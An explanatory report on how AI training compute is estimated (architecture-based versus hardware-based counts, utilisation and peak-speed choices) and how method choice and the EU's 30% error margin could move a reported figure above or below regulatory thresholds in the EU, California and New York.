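# How the choice of estimation method can lower reported AI training compute

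## What is a training compute figure, and what depends on it?

A training compute figure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts the training compute of the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958, at 7 × 10^5 FLOP. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twenty orders of magnitude more.

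Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have since written such counts into law. If training a model took more than a set number of operations, its developer has duties to the authorities or the public, such as providing risk assessments and reporting incidents. The developer calculates the number of operations itself.

### Why operations can be counted

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed pattern of calculations, called its architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Models for images and sound split their inputs similarly. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts its data well.

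For each batch of tokens, the computer makes two passes through the model. In the forward pass, it combines the tokens with the parameters, layer by layer, to produce a prediction, typically of the next token. In the backward pass, it goes back through the same layers and calculates how a small change to each parameter would have altered the prediction's error. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

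The architecture determines most of this arithmetic in advance. For example, a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million parameters. For every token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one of the inputs and adds up the products, which takes about two million operations whatever the token is. Someone who knows the design and the amount of data can therefore work out a total before training starts.

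Published training compute figures are estimates because no tool reliably measures the total. *Please Report Your Compute* tested profilers, programs that record what a chip does while it runs, and found that they sometimes counted too many operations and sometimes too few.

A count of operations (FLOP) also differs from a speed (FLOP/s), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second. For example, an Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). About a thousand A100s running at top speed would take a year to perform 10^25 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

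### Two ways to count

The architecture-based count calculates compute from the model's design and the data it processed. For most language models, it is commonly shortened to 6ND, which is six operations (roughly two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass) times the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Training that model on a sample of 1,000 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. They estimate about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for all of its pre-training, the long first phase on general data.

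The hardware-based count multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that training achieved. It can be done without knowing the model's design, but it requires an accurate value for utilisation.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 40 days (about 3.46 million seconds) on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the developer estimates utilisation at 40%.

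- Architecture-based: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Hardware-based: 5,000 × 3.46 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The second figure is 15% higher, though the developer made no arithmetic error in either. The chips may have done work that the formula leaves out, or the 40% may be slightly too high; at 35% the two counts would nearly agree. A 15% gap is fairly small. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread.

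Which count is more reliable depends on the model. *Please Report Your Compute* describes the architecture-based count as generally more accurate, but the hardware-based count as often easier to calculate for complicated designs. Erben and colleagues treat the hardware-based count as an upper bound because it usually includes everything the chips did, even work that a legal definition might exclude.

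### Why regulators use the figure

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve chips and settle the model's size in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether a model will pass a threshold. Developers can't test what a model can do until there is a model to test, or count its users until it is released.

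Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high compute threshold applies to companies that can afford very large runs and not to most smaller ones.

The third reason is that training compute is linked to capability, and the evidence for this is good but limited. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, following regular patterns known as scaling laws. Erben and colleagues reproduce data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which larger training runs are clearly associated with better prediction of the next token. Better prediction tends to improve average performance across many tasks, although compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should then examine by other means.

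Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year, and cheap improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as using five to twenty times more training compute. Capability is also only a rough guide to harm. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk.

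### The thresholds

The EU applies two training compute thresholds, which the European Commission explains in the *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI models. California applies one, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises the state's definition. New York has enacted another in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate has published the amended text.

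| Training compute above | Where | Applies from | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | 2 August 2025 | The Commission regards a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as a general-purpose AI model, and its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | 2 August 2025 | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. |
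| 10^26 operations | California | 1 January 2026 | The developer must make standardised safety and transparency disclosures and report safety incidents. |
| 10^26 operations | New York | 1 January 2027 | The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. |

Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, lies above both European figures and below the American one.

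The two European numbers differ in legal weight. The 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act itself and works as a presumption. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the extra duties end if the European Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as subject to those duties. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines and is only indicative, so the rules may still cover a versatile model below it and may not cover a narrow model above it. According to the Commission, this is the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, which the 6ND formula would put at about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

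Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In the two states, developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from such a company for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to American Legal Blogger, Illinois has adopted the same figure of 10^26 in a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its reporting and audit duties begin a year later.

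The laws differ in what they count. California and New York include the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) and other material modifications. They count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones. The EU measures cumulative training compute, which includes compute used for activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before release. The Act's recitals list generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) as one of these activities.

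### Who produces the figure

Under each of these laws, the developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, how large the model is and how many tokens it was trained on, but outsiders seldom do. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among companies building reasoning models, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. Cloud companies that rent out chips could in principle check a developer's chip use, but the same study found it unclear whether regulators have the legal authority to demand these companies' records.

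The developer also picks the method. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standardised way of measuring training compute, and Erben and colleagues said the same a year later. The EU guidelines accept either kind of count, with an error margin of 30%. No European technical standard is being prepared that would settle which method to use. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

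The developer may then have to report the result, depending on the jurisdiction. In the EU, it notifies the Commission when a model meets the 10^25 threshold, and it keeps documentation of its computational resources that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request. In New York, the developer decides for itself whether it meets the threshold, and it may never disclose the figure. The New York State Senate's text does not list training compute among the required contents of a transparency report or of a large developer's registration with the state, although the office in charge may ask for more.

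When a model's training compute is close to a regulatory threshold, the choice of estimation method can determine whether the reported figure falls above or below it. Suppose the invented run were 50% longer, with 15 trillion tokens and 60 days on the same chips. The architecture-based count would be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based count would be 1.04 × 10^25, and only the second is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute used for the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They are right about models far above a threshold, since no reasonable choice of method would bring those models under it.

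## What do the rules let a developer choose?

The European Union has the most detailed rules on estimating training compute, and they let the developer choose the method. The rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. California and New York define which training counts towards their thresholds, but neither state's law names an estimation method.

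### Two definitions of training compute

"Training compute" has two meanings in the annex, one for each European threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which under the European Commission's general rule is all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

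Suppose a developer uses 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model's parameters and another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training texts for it with a second model. The narrower definition counts only the parameter updates, giving 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while the wider one counts both, giving 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The wider definition applies to the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

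The developer can't choose between the two definitions, but it must decide which activities the wider one covers. The Commission gave examples rather than a complete list, which it thought was not feasible because the activities vary so much and change so quickly. Developers should include the generation of private synthetic data, for instance, but "need not" include operations that chips repeat to save memory, so they can choose whether to count those. Two developers with identical training runs can therefore be estimating different totals.

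### A free choice of method

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough. The Commission describes the hardware-based and architecture-based counts and lets developers use either, "as appropriate to what is being estimated". That phrase seems to allow different methods for different parts of the same run. A developer could estimate pre-training compute from the model's design and reinforcement learning compute from records of chip use. The annex does not require a developer to use one method for the whole run, to use the same method for its next model, or to report both results when it has calculated both.

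For the hardware-based count, a developer whose number of chips changes during training calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

The annex does not explain how to measure utilisation or which peak speed to use. A chip has several peak speeds because it can do arithmetic in several number formats, and it works faster in formats that use fewer bits per number. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), included a rule that developers who used one type of chip with different formats should take a weighted average of the speeds. The final text mentions averaging only for different types of chip.

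The Commission kept a rule that developers must count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, so a developer can't lower its count by arguing that low-precision operations should count for less.

For the architecture-based count, the developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each full pass, forward and backward. The Commission accepts the short formula, 6ND, for "some dense large language models". Dense models use all their parameters for every token. A model counts as large if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context (the text it can take in at once). Almost all current language models meet this test, because they have billions of parameters and one-twelfth of even a million-token input is only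 about 83,000.

The draft allowed the short formula for any large model based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That formula counted only the parameters active in each pass. The final text has no short formula for models that are not dense, so their developers have to use the general formula or find another method.

The European Commission's own examples show how much a developer may assume. To justify the 10^23 threshold, it estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. It used the short formula for six. For the other two, it took the chip-hours from the models' published documentation and assumed 50% utilisation.

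One of those two, an image generator, took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. At 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that comes to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounded to 10^23. Assuming 40% utilisation instead would have given 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP and put the model below the threshold.

In return for this freedom, the Commission expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainties in the result.

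### The 30% margin

A developer's estimate must be accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The 30% is a share of the reported figure, not the true one, so if a developer reports R, the true amount must lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. If the true amount is T, the developer can therefore report anything from 77% of it (T/1.3) to 143% of it (T/0.7). The highest permitted report is about 1.86 times the lowest.

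| True training compute (FLOP) | Lowest report within the margin | Highest report within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The Commission set the margin at 30% of the reported amount, so a report just under 10^25 is acceptable for any true amount up to almost 1.3 × 10^25. If the margin were 30% of the true amount, the same report would be acceptable for a true amount up to 1.43 × 10^25, so the Commission's wording is stricter for developers who report too little.

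Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' counts differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Two counts that far apart can both fall within the 30% margin, as long as the true amount lies roughly between them.

The reporting range, which is the highest figure that permitted methods give for one run divided by the lowest, can also exceed 1.86. The 30% margin applies to error in estimating whatever the developer has to count. The Commission allows developers to leave out repeated operations, so doing this is not an error, and a developer that does it still has the full 30% for its estimate of the rest.

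The April 2025 draft had no overall margin, but the Commission would presume that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. This tolerance was for shortcuts in a calculation, such as leaving out a small term, whose effect anyone with the model's design can check by doing the calculation in full. The final rule's 30% margin isn't directly comparable, because it covers the whole difference between the reported and true amounts, including errors from poor records or a badly estimated utilisation. However, the final text has no separate limit on shortcuts, so a developer could use the entire margin on them.

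The Commission explained that the margin allows for the difficulty of making precise estimates, for example before training is complete. The annex keeps the margin at 30% even after training has finished, when the developer can look up how many chips it used and how many tokens it processed.

### Can a developer use the margin as a discount?

Suppose a developer's records show that it used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it has no serious doubt about them. Could it report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP because the true amount is within 30% of that figure?

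The developer could argue that the guidelines, read literally, allow its estimate of 9.5 × 10^24. They require an estimate to be accurate within 30% "in the providers' best judgement", and this developer does judge that its estimate is. On this reading, every developer could report up to 23% less than its true total.

This reading is probably wrong. The developer's best judgement of its training compute is 1.2 × 10^25. It picked 9.5 × 10^24 because that is below the threshold, then checked that the gap between the two figures was within the margin, so the lower figure is not an estimate. The Commission introduced the margin because precise estimates can be difficult, and this developer had no such difficulty. It would also struggle to document the lower figure truthfully, since no method or assumption produces that figure from its records.

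The AI Act itself is a bigger obstacle, and Commission guidelines cannot change it. According to the European Commission's consultation, the presumption of systemic risk applies when the cumulative compute used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It does not depend on what the developer reported. The duty to notify begins when the model meets that condition, or when it becomes known that it will. A developer that knows it used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore knows that its model meets the condition.

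The margin does protect a developer that makes an honest low estimate. Suppose a developer with incomplete records estimates utilisation at 38% and arrives at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilisation was actually 46%, so the true amount was 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is over the threshold and the developer has not notified the Commission, but it has followed the guidelines. The margin no longer protects the developer if it later discovers the true utilisation, because it then knows that the model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

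The longer of the two invented runs described earlier is a harder case. Its architecture-based count was 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and its hardware-based count was 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that calculates both and relies on the lower one has not necessarily made a false statement, because the annex permits either method and the two figures are well within 30% of each other.

Whether 9.0 × 10^24 is the developer's best judgement depends on why it preferred that figure. If it believes that the difference came from chips repeating operations, which it need not count, the lower figure is the better estimate. But if it believes that the formula missed real training work, and it chose the formula because the result was below 10^25, it has reported a figure that it thinks is too low.

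### Proving that a figure is knowingly low

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" infringes the Act, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to mislead it. But to show negligence, it has to say what a careful developer would have done, and its own guidelines allow any method and an error of up to 30%.

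The report of 9.5 × 10^24 falls outside the margin only if the true amount was above 1.235 × 10^25. Even then, the developer can reply that it honestly believed the figure was within 30%, since the test depends on its own judgement. The dispute is then about whether that belief was careless. If the true amount was between 10^25 and 1.235 × 10^25, the Commission can't prove anything from the size of the error and needs evidence of what the developer believed at the time.

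That evidence would be inside the company, in training logs, chip budgets, cloud invoices, or an earlier version of the calculation with a higher result. The developer may also have used a different figure elsewhere. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper by industry lobbyists, points out that developers have to track training compute for other purposes under the Act, such as working out energy consumption. A company that based its energy figures on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would find it hard to defend 9.5 × 10^24 as its best judgement.

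Documentation also helps, because the AI Office can compare a developer's written assumption, such as 38% utilisation, with the logs. The draft guidelines would have had developers include the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of the method in their notification. But a developer whose estimate is below 10^25 does not have to notify, so the AI Office sees the low estimates that most need checking only if it asks for them.

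The Office has begun to ask developers for information, though not necessarily about compute. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. The Office can also run its own evaluations of models, but testing what a model can do does not reveal how many operations went into training it.

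Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that such access is necessary, but that the Office's enforcement relies on definitions that it has little power over and that developers partly set by their own criteria. The paper mainly concerns safety decisions, such as when a company stops testing. The criticism applies at least as well to training compute, where the developer chooses the method, judges its accuracy and holds the records.

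### What has changed since 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mostly concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in regulated products. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaced only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The EU explained in the law's preamble that these codes have limited legal effect and do not need such formal approval. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) that the amendment does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

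The same law now lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its books and data, and question its staff, which would be useful for checking compute figures. However, this power applies to the Office's supervision of AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, while the duties that depend on training compute apply to the underlying models. It is unclear whether the Office could use records from such an inspection to challenge a model's compute figure. The law allows the records to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the compute threshold is part of that Act.

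The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting within three months. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*. At that time, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

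The Commission could also narrow the choice of method. Article 53(5) of the Act, which the amendment left in place, empowers it to specify how developers measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation, so that the results are comparable and verifiable. The Commission needs no special power to change its guidelines, and it has said it will review them as developers gain experience and the technology changes.

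### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a much shorter definition. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks) above the 10^26 threshold, and it lists the stages of training that count toward the threshold. It includes no method for estimating compute, no error margin and no list of exclusions.

The law's phrase "computing for the original training run" could mean every operation the chips performed, including repeated ones, or only those the training needed. It is also unclear whether a developer must count anything beyond the listed stages, such as generating synthetic data.

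SB 53 applies to a company that has started to train a frontier model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it has not used that many yet. A developer's internal compute budget for the run is therefore direct evidence of whether the law covers that developer.

The lack of a margin could hurt or help developers. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations but calculated 9.5 × 10^25 could point to an official tolerance in Europe, but not under the state's law. But the state would have to establish the true amount by some method, and because the law doesn't specify one, the developer could dispute the result using a different method.

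New York copied this definition almost word for word when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original version, signed three months earlier, covered models distilled from a frontier model, and other models if their training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The amendment removed the distillation provision and the cost condition. The law can now cover cheaper training runs, but its scope depends more heavily on the operation count.

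The two states differ in who could settle the open questions. Cooley notes that New York gave broad rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, while California gave no similar authority to the agency in charge of its law. New York's office could probably prescribe a counting method by regulation, while California would probably need a new law or a court ruling to settle on one.

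| | EU, 10^25 threshold | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | All compute that contributed to capabilities, with some exceptions | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same as California |
| Method | Any | None named | None named |
| Error margin | 30% of the reported figure | None | None |
| Record of how the developer made the estimate | Expected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
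| Who could prescribe a method | European Commission | Legislature | Department of Financial Services |

### What industry asked for

Much of the European approach matches earlier recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) recommends that developers count all operations equally, because the Forum considers the total number of operations the main driver of capability.

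The Forum also recommended that methods be "context dependent". It considers a formula based on the model's design more precise and often preferable, but accepts a rougher count, chip time multiplied by peak speed, for a first assessment. The developer can then use the gap between that first result and a threshold to help decide whether a more precise count is worthwhile.

This works well for ruling models out. The shorter of the two invented runs used 5,000 chips for 40 days, which would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. Chips can't run faster than that, so this figure is a ceiling, and a developer whose ceiling is below the threshold needs no further estimate. This run's ceiling is above the 10^25 threshold, so its developer has to go on to the formula, which gives 6.0 × 10^24, comfortably below the threshold. The Forum's principles are less helpful when two careful counts fall on opposite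 sides of a threshold, because they include no rule for deciding between them.

Several of the other principles reduce the count or the number of reports:

- Developers leave out operations that chips repeat to save memory.
- They leave out versions and branches of a model that they discard.
- They may use any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the layer that turns tokens into numbers.
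- They count a separately trained component, such as a safety filter, as a separate model. If they combine several models and train the result further, they count all of the compute.
- If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, they report only the best one in each period, for example every six months. The developer's own evaluation can decide which is best.

There is a strong case for leaving out repeated operations, because they add nothing to a model's capabilities. A developer with more memory could train an identical model without them. The case for leaving out discarded branches is weaker. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the final model does not explicitly include information from them, but developers learn from them which designs and settings work. The Commission's guidelines still exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn.

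In the Commission's 2025 consultation, industry lobbyists wrote in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that no standard method of measuring training compute existed, and that companies should be able to rely on "robust estimation methods" if they were prepared to explain their calculations. The final guidelines are close to that request. The lobbyists also wanted private synthetic data left out of the count and the threshold raised from 10^25 to 10^26, but the Commission did neither.

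The lobbyists acknowledged that, without a standard method, measurements from different companies may not be comparable. They urged the AI Office to support international work on a common method.

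## How much can a hardware-based count vary?

The European Commission writes the hardware-based count as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the utilisation. Raising any factor by 10% raises the result by 10%. Choosing which chips and hours to count usually changes the result by about 10%, but a wrong peak speed or utilisation can double or halve it.

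### Which chips and hours belong to the run?

A developer may have many chips that take no part in a training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B (released as Llama 3.1 405B) on up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a cluster of about 24,000. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, was trained on 60 servers with eight chips each, with four more servers in reserve. Counting the reserve would raise N by 7%. The Commission's formula covers chips "used or expected to be used", so a developer can leave out a spare server until it replaces a broken one.

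The number of hours is harder to determine, because large runs are often interrupted. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. After an interruption, the chips sit idle until the job restarts, then repeat the training steps since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters). Good engineering keeps this lost time small. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures of more than 90% effective training time for Meta's chips and 97% for a ByteDance system over three months on 9,600 chips. Other runs have lost much more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions one that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but took about 57.

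Developers don't all measure training time the same way. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, gives "effective" pre-training times of 36 and 49 days for the two smaller models. The real times were longer because chips failed and restarted jobs had to queue.

A developer can count either all the hours in a run or only the hours spent training, as long as its utilisation figure covers the same hours. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, and the chips train at 40% utilisation for 90 days and are idle for the other 10. Average utilisation over the full 100 days is 36%, so multiplying 90 days by 40% gives the same count as multiplying 100 days by 36%. Multiplying 100 days by 40% makes the count 11% too high, and multiplying 90 days by 36% makes it 10% too low. The Commission defines utilisation as an average over "the duration of use", which should prevent this mismatch,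 but only if the developer knows which hours its utilisation figure covers.

When a training run restarts from a checkpoint, it loses the results of any steps taken since that checkpoint and has to repeat those steps. A hardware-based count normally includes the lost steps because the chips performed them. But they added nothing to the finished model, and the Commission's general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so a developer has a good argument for subtracting them. The amount is small if the developer saves checkpoints often.

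### Which peak speed applies?

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can perform per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for the H100. The chip has 132 processors, each able to perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the relevant circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. This gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 TFLOP/s.

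The same chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at about 1,979 TFLOP/s. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are double the ordinary ones but apply only when half the numbers in each small block are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The sparse 16-bit speed is therefore also 1,979 TFLOP/s, and a developer that uses this datasheet figure for an ordinary 16-bit run doubles its count by mistake.

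Erben and colleagues advise developers to use the peak for the number format in which they trained, and a sparse peak only if the training used that kind of sparsity. Many runs mix formats, however, and the Commission's annex has no rule for averaging them. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, use this formula:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (16-bit operations ÷ 16-bit peak + 8-bit operations ÷ 8-bit peak)

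Suppose an H100 performs 80% of its operations in 8-bit and 20% in 16-bit. The formula gives an effective peak of 1,649 TFLOP/s. A plain average of the two peaks, weighted by the same percentages, gives 1,781, which is 8% too high. The chip takes twice as long over each 16-bit operation, so it spends more than 20% of its time on 16-bit work.

For chips that handle several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest a cruder rule of using the smallest format's peak. This can overstate the total, which they accept as the safer error for a regulator.

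If a developer has measured utilisation properly, the choice of peak doesn't affect the compute count. Utilisation is the achieved speed divided by the peak, so multiplying it by the same peak gives the achieved speed. Pedersen and colleagues saw this in a run on 6,144 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit alone. The reported utilisation rose because the 16-bit peak is lower, but the chips' actual speed stayed about the same.

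The choice between the 8-bit and 16-bit peak matters when a developer assumes a utilisation or takes one from another source. If the developer assumes 50%, the operation count is twice as high with the 8-bit peak as with the 16-bit peak.

### What does utilisation measure?

Engineers use the word for at least three different quantities:

- **Model FLOP utilisation** counts only the operations that the model's design requires.
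- **Hardware FLOP utilisation** also counts operations that the chips repeat, for example to save memory.
- **The busy share**, which many monitoring tools display as "GPU utilisation", is the percentage of time during which a chip was running any program at all.

Google researchers introduced the first two measures in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. They reported 46.2% model FLOP utilisation and 57.8% hardware FLOP utilisation for the same run. A count based on the second figure is 25% higher than one based on the first. A European developer need not count repeated operations, so it can use the lower figure, which is probably the better choice.

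The busy share does not belong in the formula, because a chip can count as busy while it waits for data from other chips, and even a chip that calculates all the time falls short of its peak. Pedersen and colleagues ran a long 16-bit multiplication on an H100 and found that heat and power limits held its clock to an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second. The peak is calculated at 1.83 billion, so the chip could reach only about 74% of it. A developer that used a busy share of 95% for a run with 40% model FLOP utilisation would report more than twice the true amount of compute.

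Published figures for model FLOP utilisation vary widely. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35% to 50% as the range considered healthy, but the training jobs they reviewed in a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20%. Many of those jobs were smaller and more experimental than a flagship training run, so the average is a poor guide to what a leading developer achieves on its largest models.

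Using model FLOP utilisation also makes the hardware-based count less independent of the architecture-based count than it looks. To calculate utilisation, a developer works out the required operations from the model's design, then divides them by the training time and the hardware's peak speed. Multiplying utilisation by the same time and peak speed gives the architecture-based count again, including any mistake in it.

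Errors in measured utilisation can make a hardware-based count much too high. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 chips whose software reported 54% utilisation. That figure was calculated as if parts of the model worked on 2,048 numbers per token, when they worked on 512. Using the model's actual design lowered the figure to 18%. A developer that used the original figure would have reported almost three times as many operations as the job performed.

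A developer can avoid this by reading counters built into the chips. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of cycles in which a chip's matrix circuits are active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. Across 608 training jobs, this method and the software's own figures gave almost identical averages of about 25%. For individual jobs, the two differed by an average of 6 percentage points, a quarter of the typical value. The gap was smaller in larger jobs, averaging below 5 points in those with 768 chips or more.

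The counters are also biased upward. Chips process numbers in fixed blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, and the counters include the arithmetic on those zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this raised the count by an average of 2% to 3% for large calculations with suitable dimensions. Counters also include repeated operations. In one case they showed 34% utilisation while the training software reported 26%, and most of the gap came from repeated forward passes. The 34% figure described the chips' activity more accurately, but the 26% figure was closer to what the Commission requires developers to count.

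### Llama 3.1 405B

Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, according to Meta's model card text in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the same figure. The card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours for all three models in the family. Mistaking that total for the largest model's hours would overstate them by 27%.

Meta trained in 16-bit, so the right peak is 989 TFLOP/s. At full peak speed, the hours come to:

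30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

The result then depends on the utilisation.

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Chip time multiplied by peak speed | 1.10 × 10^26 |
| 50% | The Commission's assumption in its own examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 43% | Meta, on 8,192 chips | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 41% | Meta, on 16,384 chips | 4.5 × 10^25 |
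| 38% | Meta, on 16,384 chips with very long texts | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 20% | Bottom of the usual range | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The first row uses the Frontier Model Forum's shortcut, which puts the model above the American threshold of 10^26. Using the utilisation that Meta measured gives less than half the threshold. Since the shortcut gives only an upper limit, a developer in this position would then make a more precise count.

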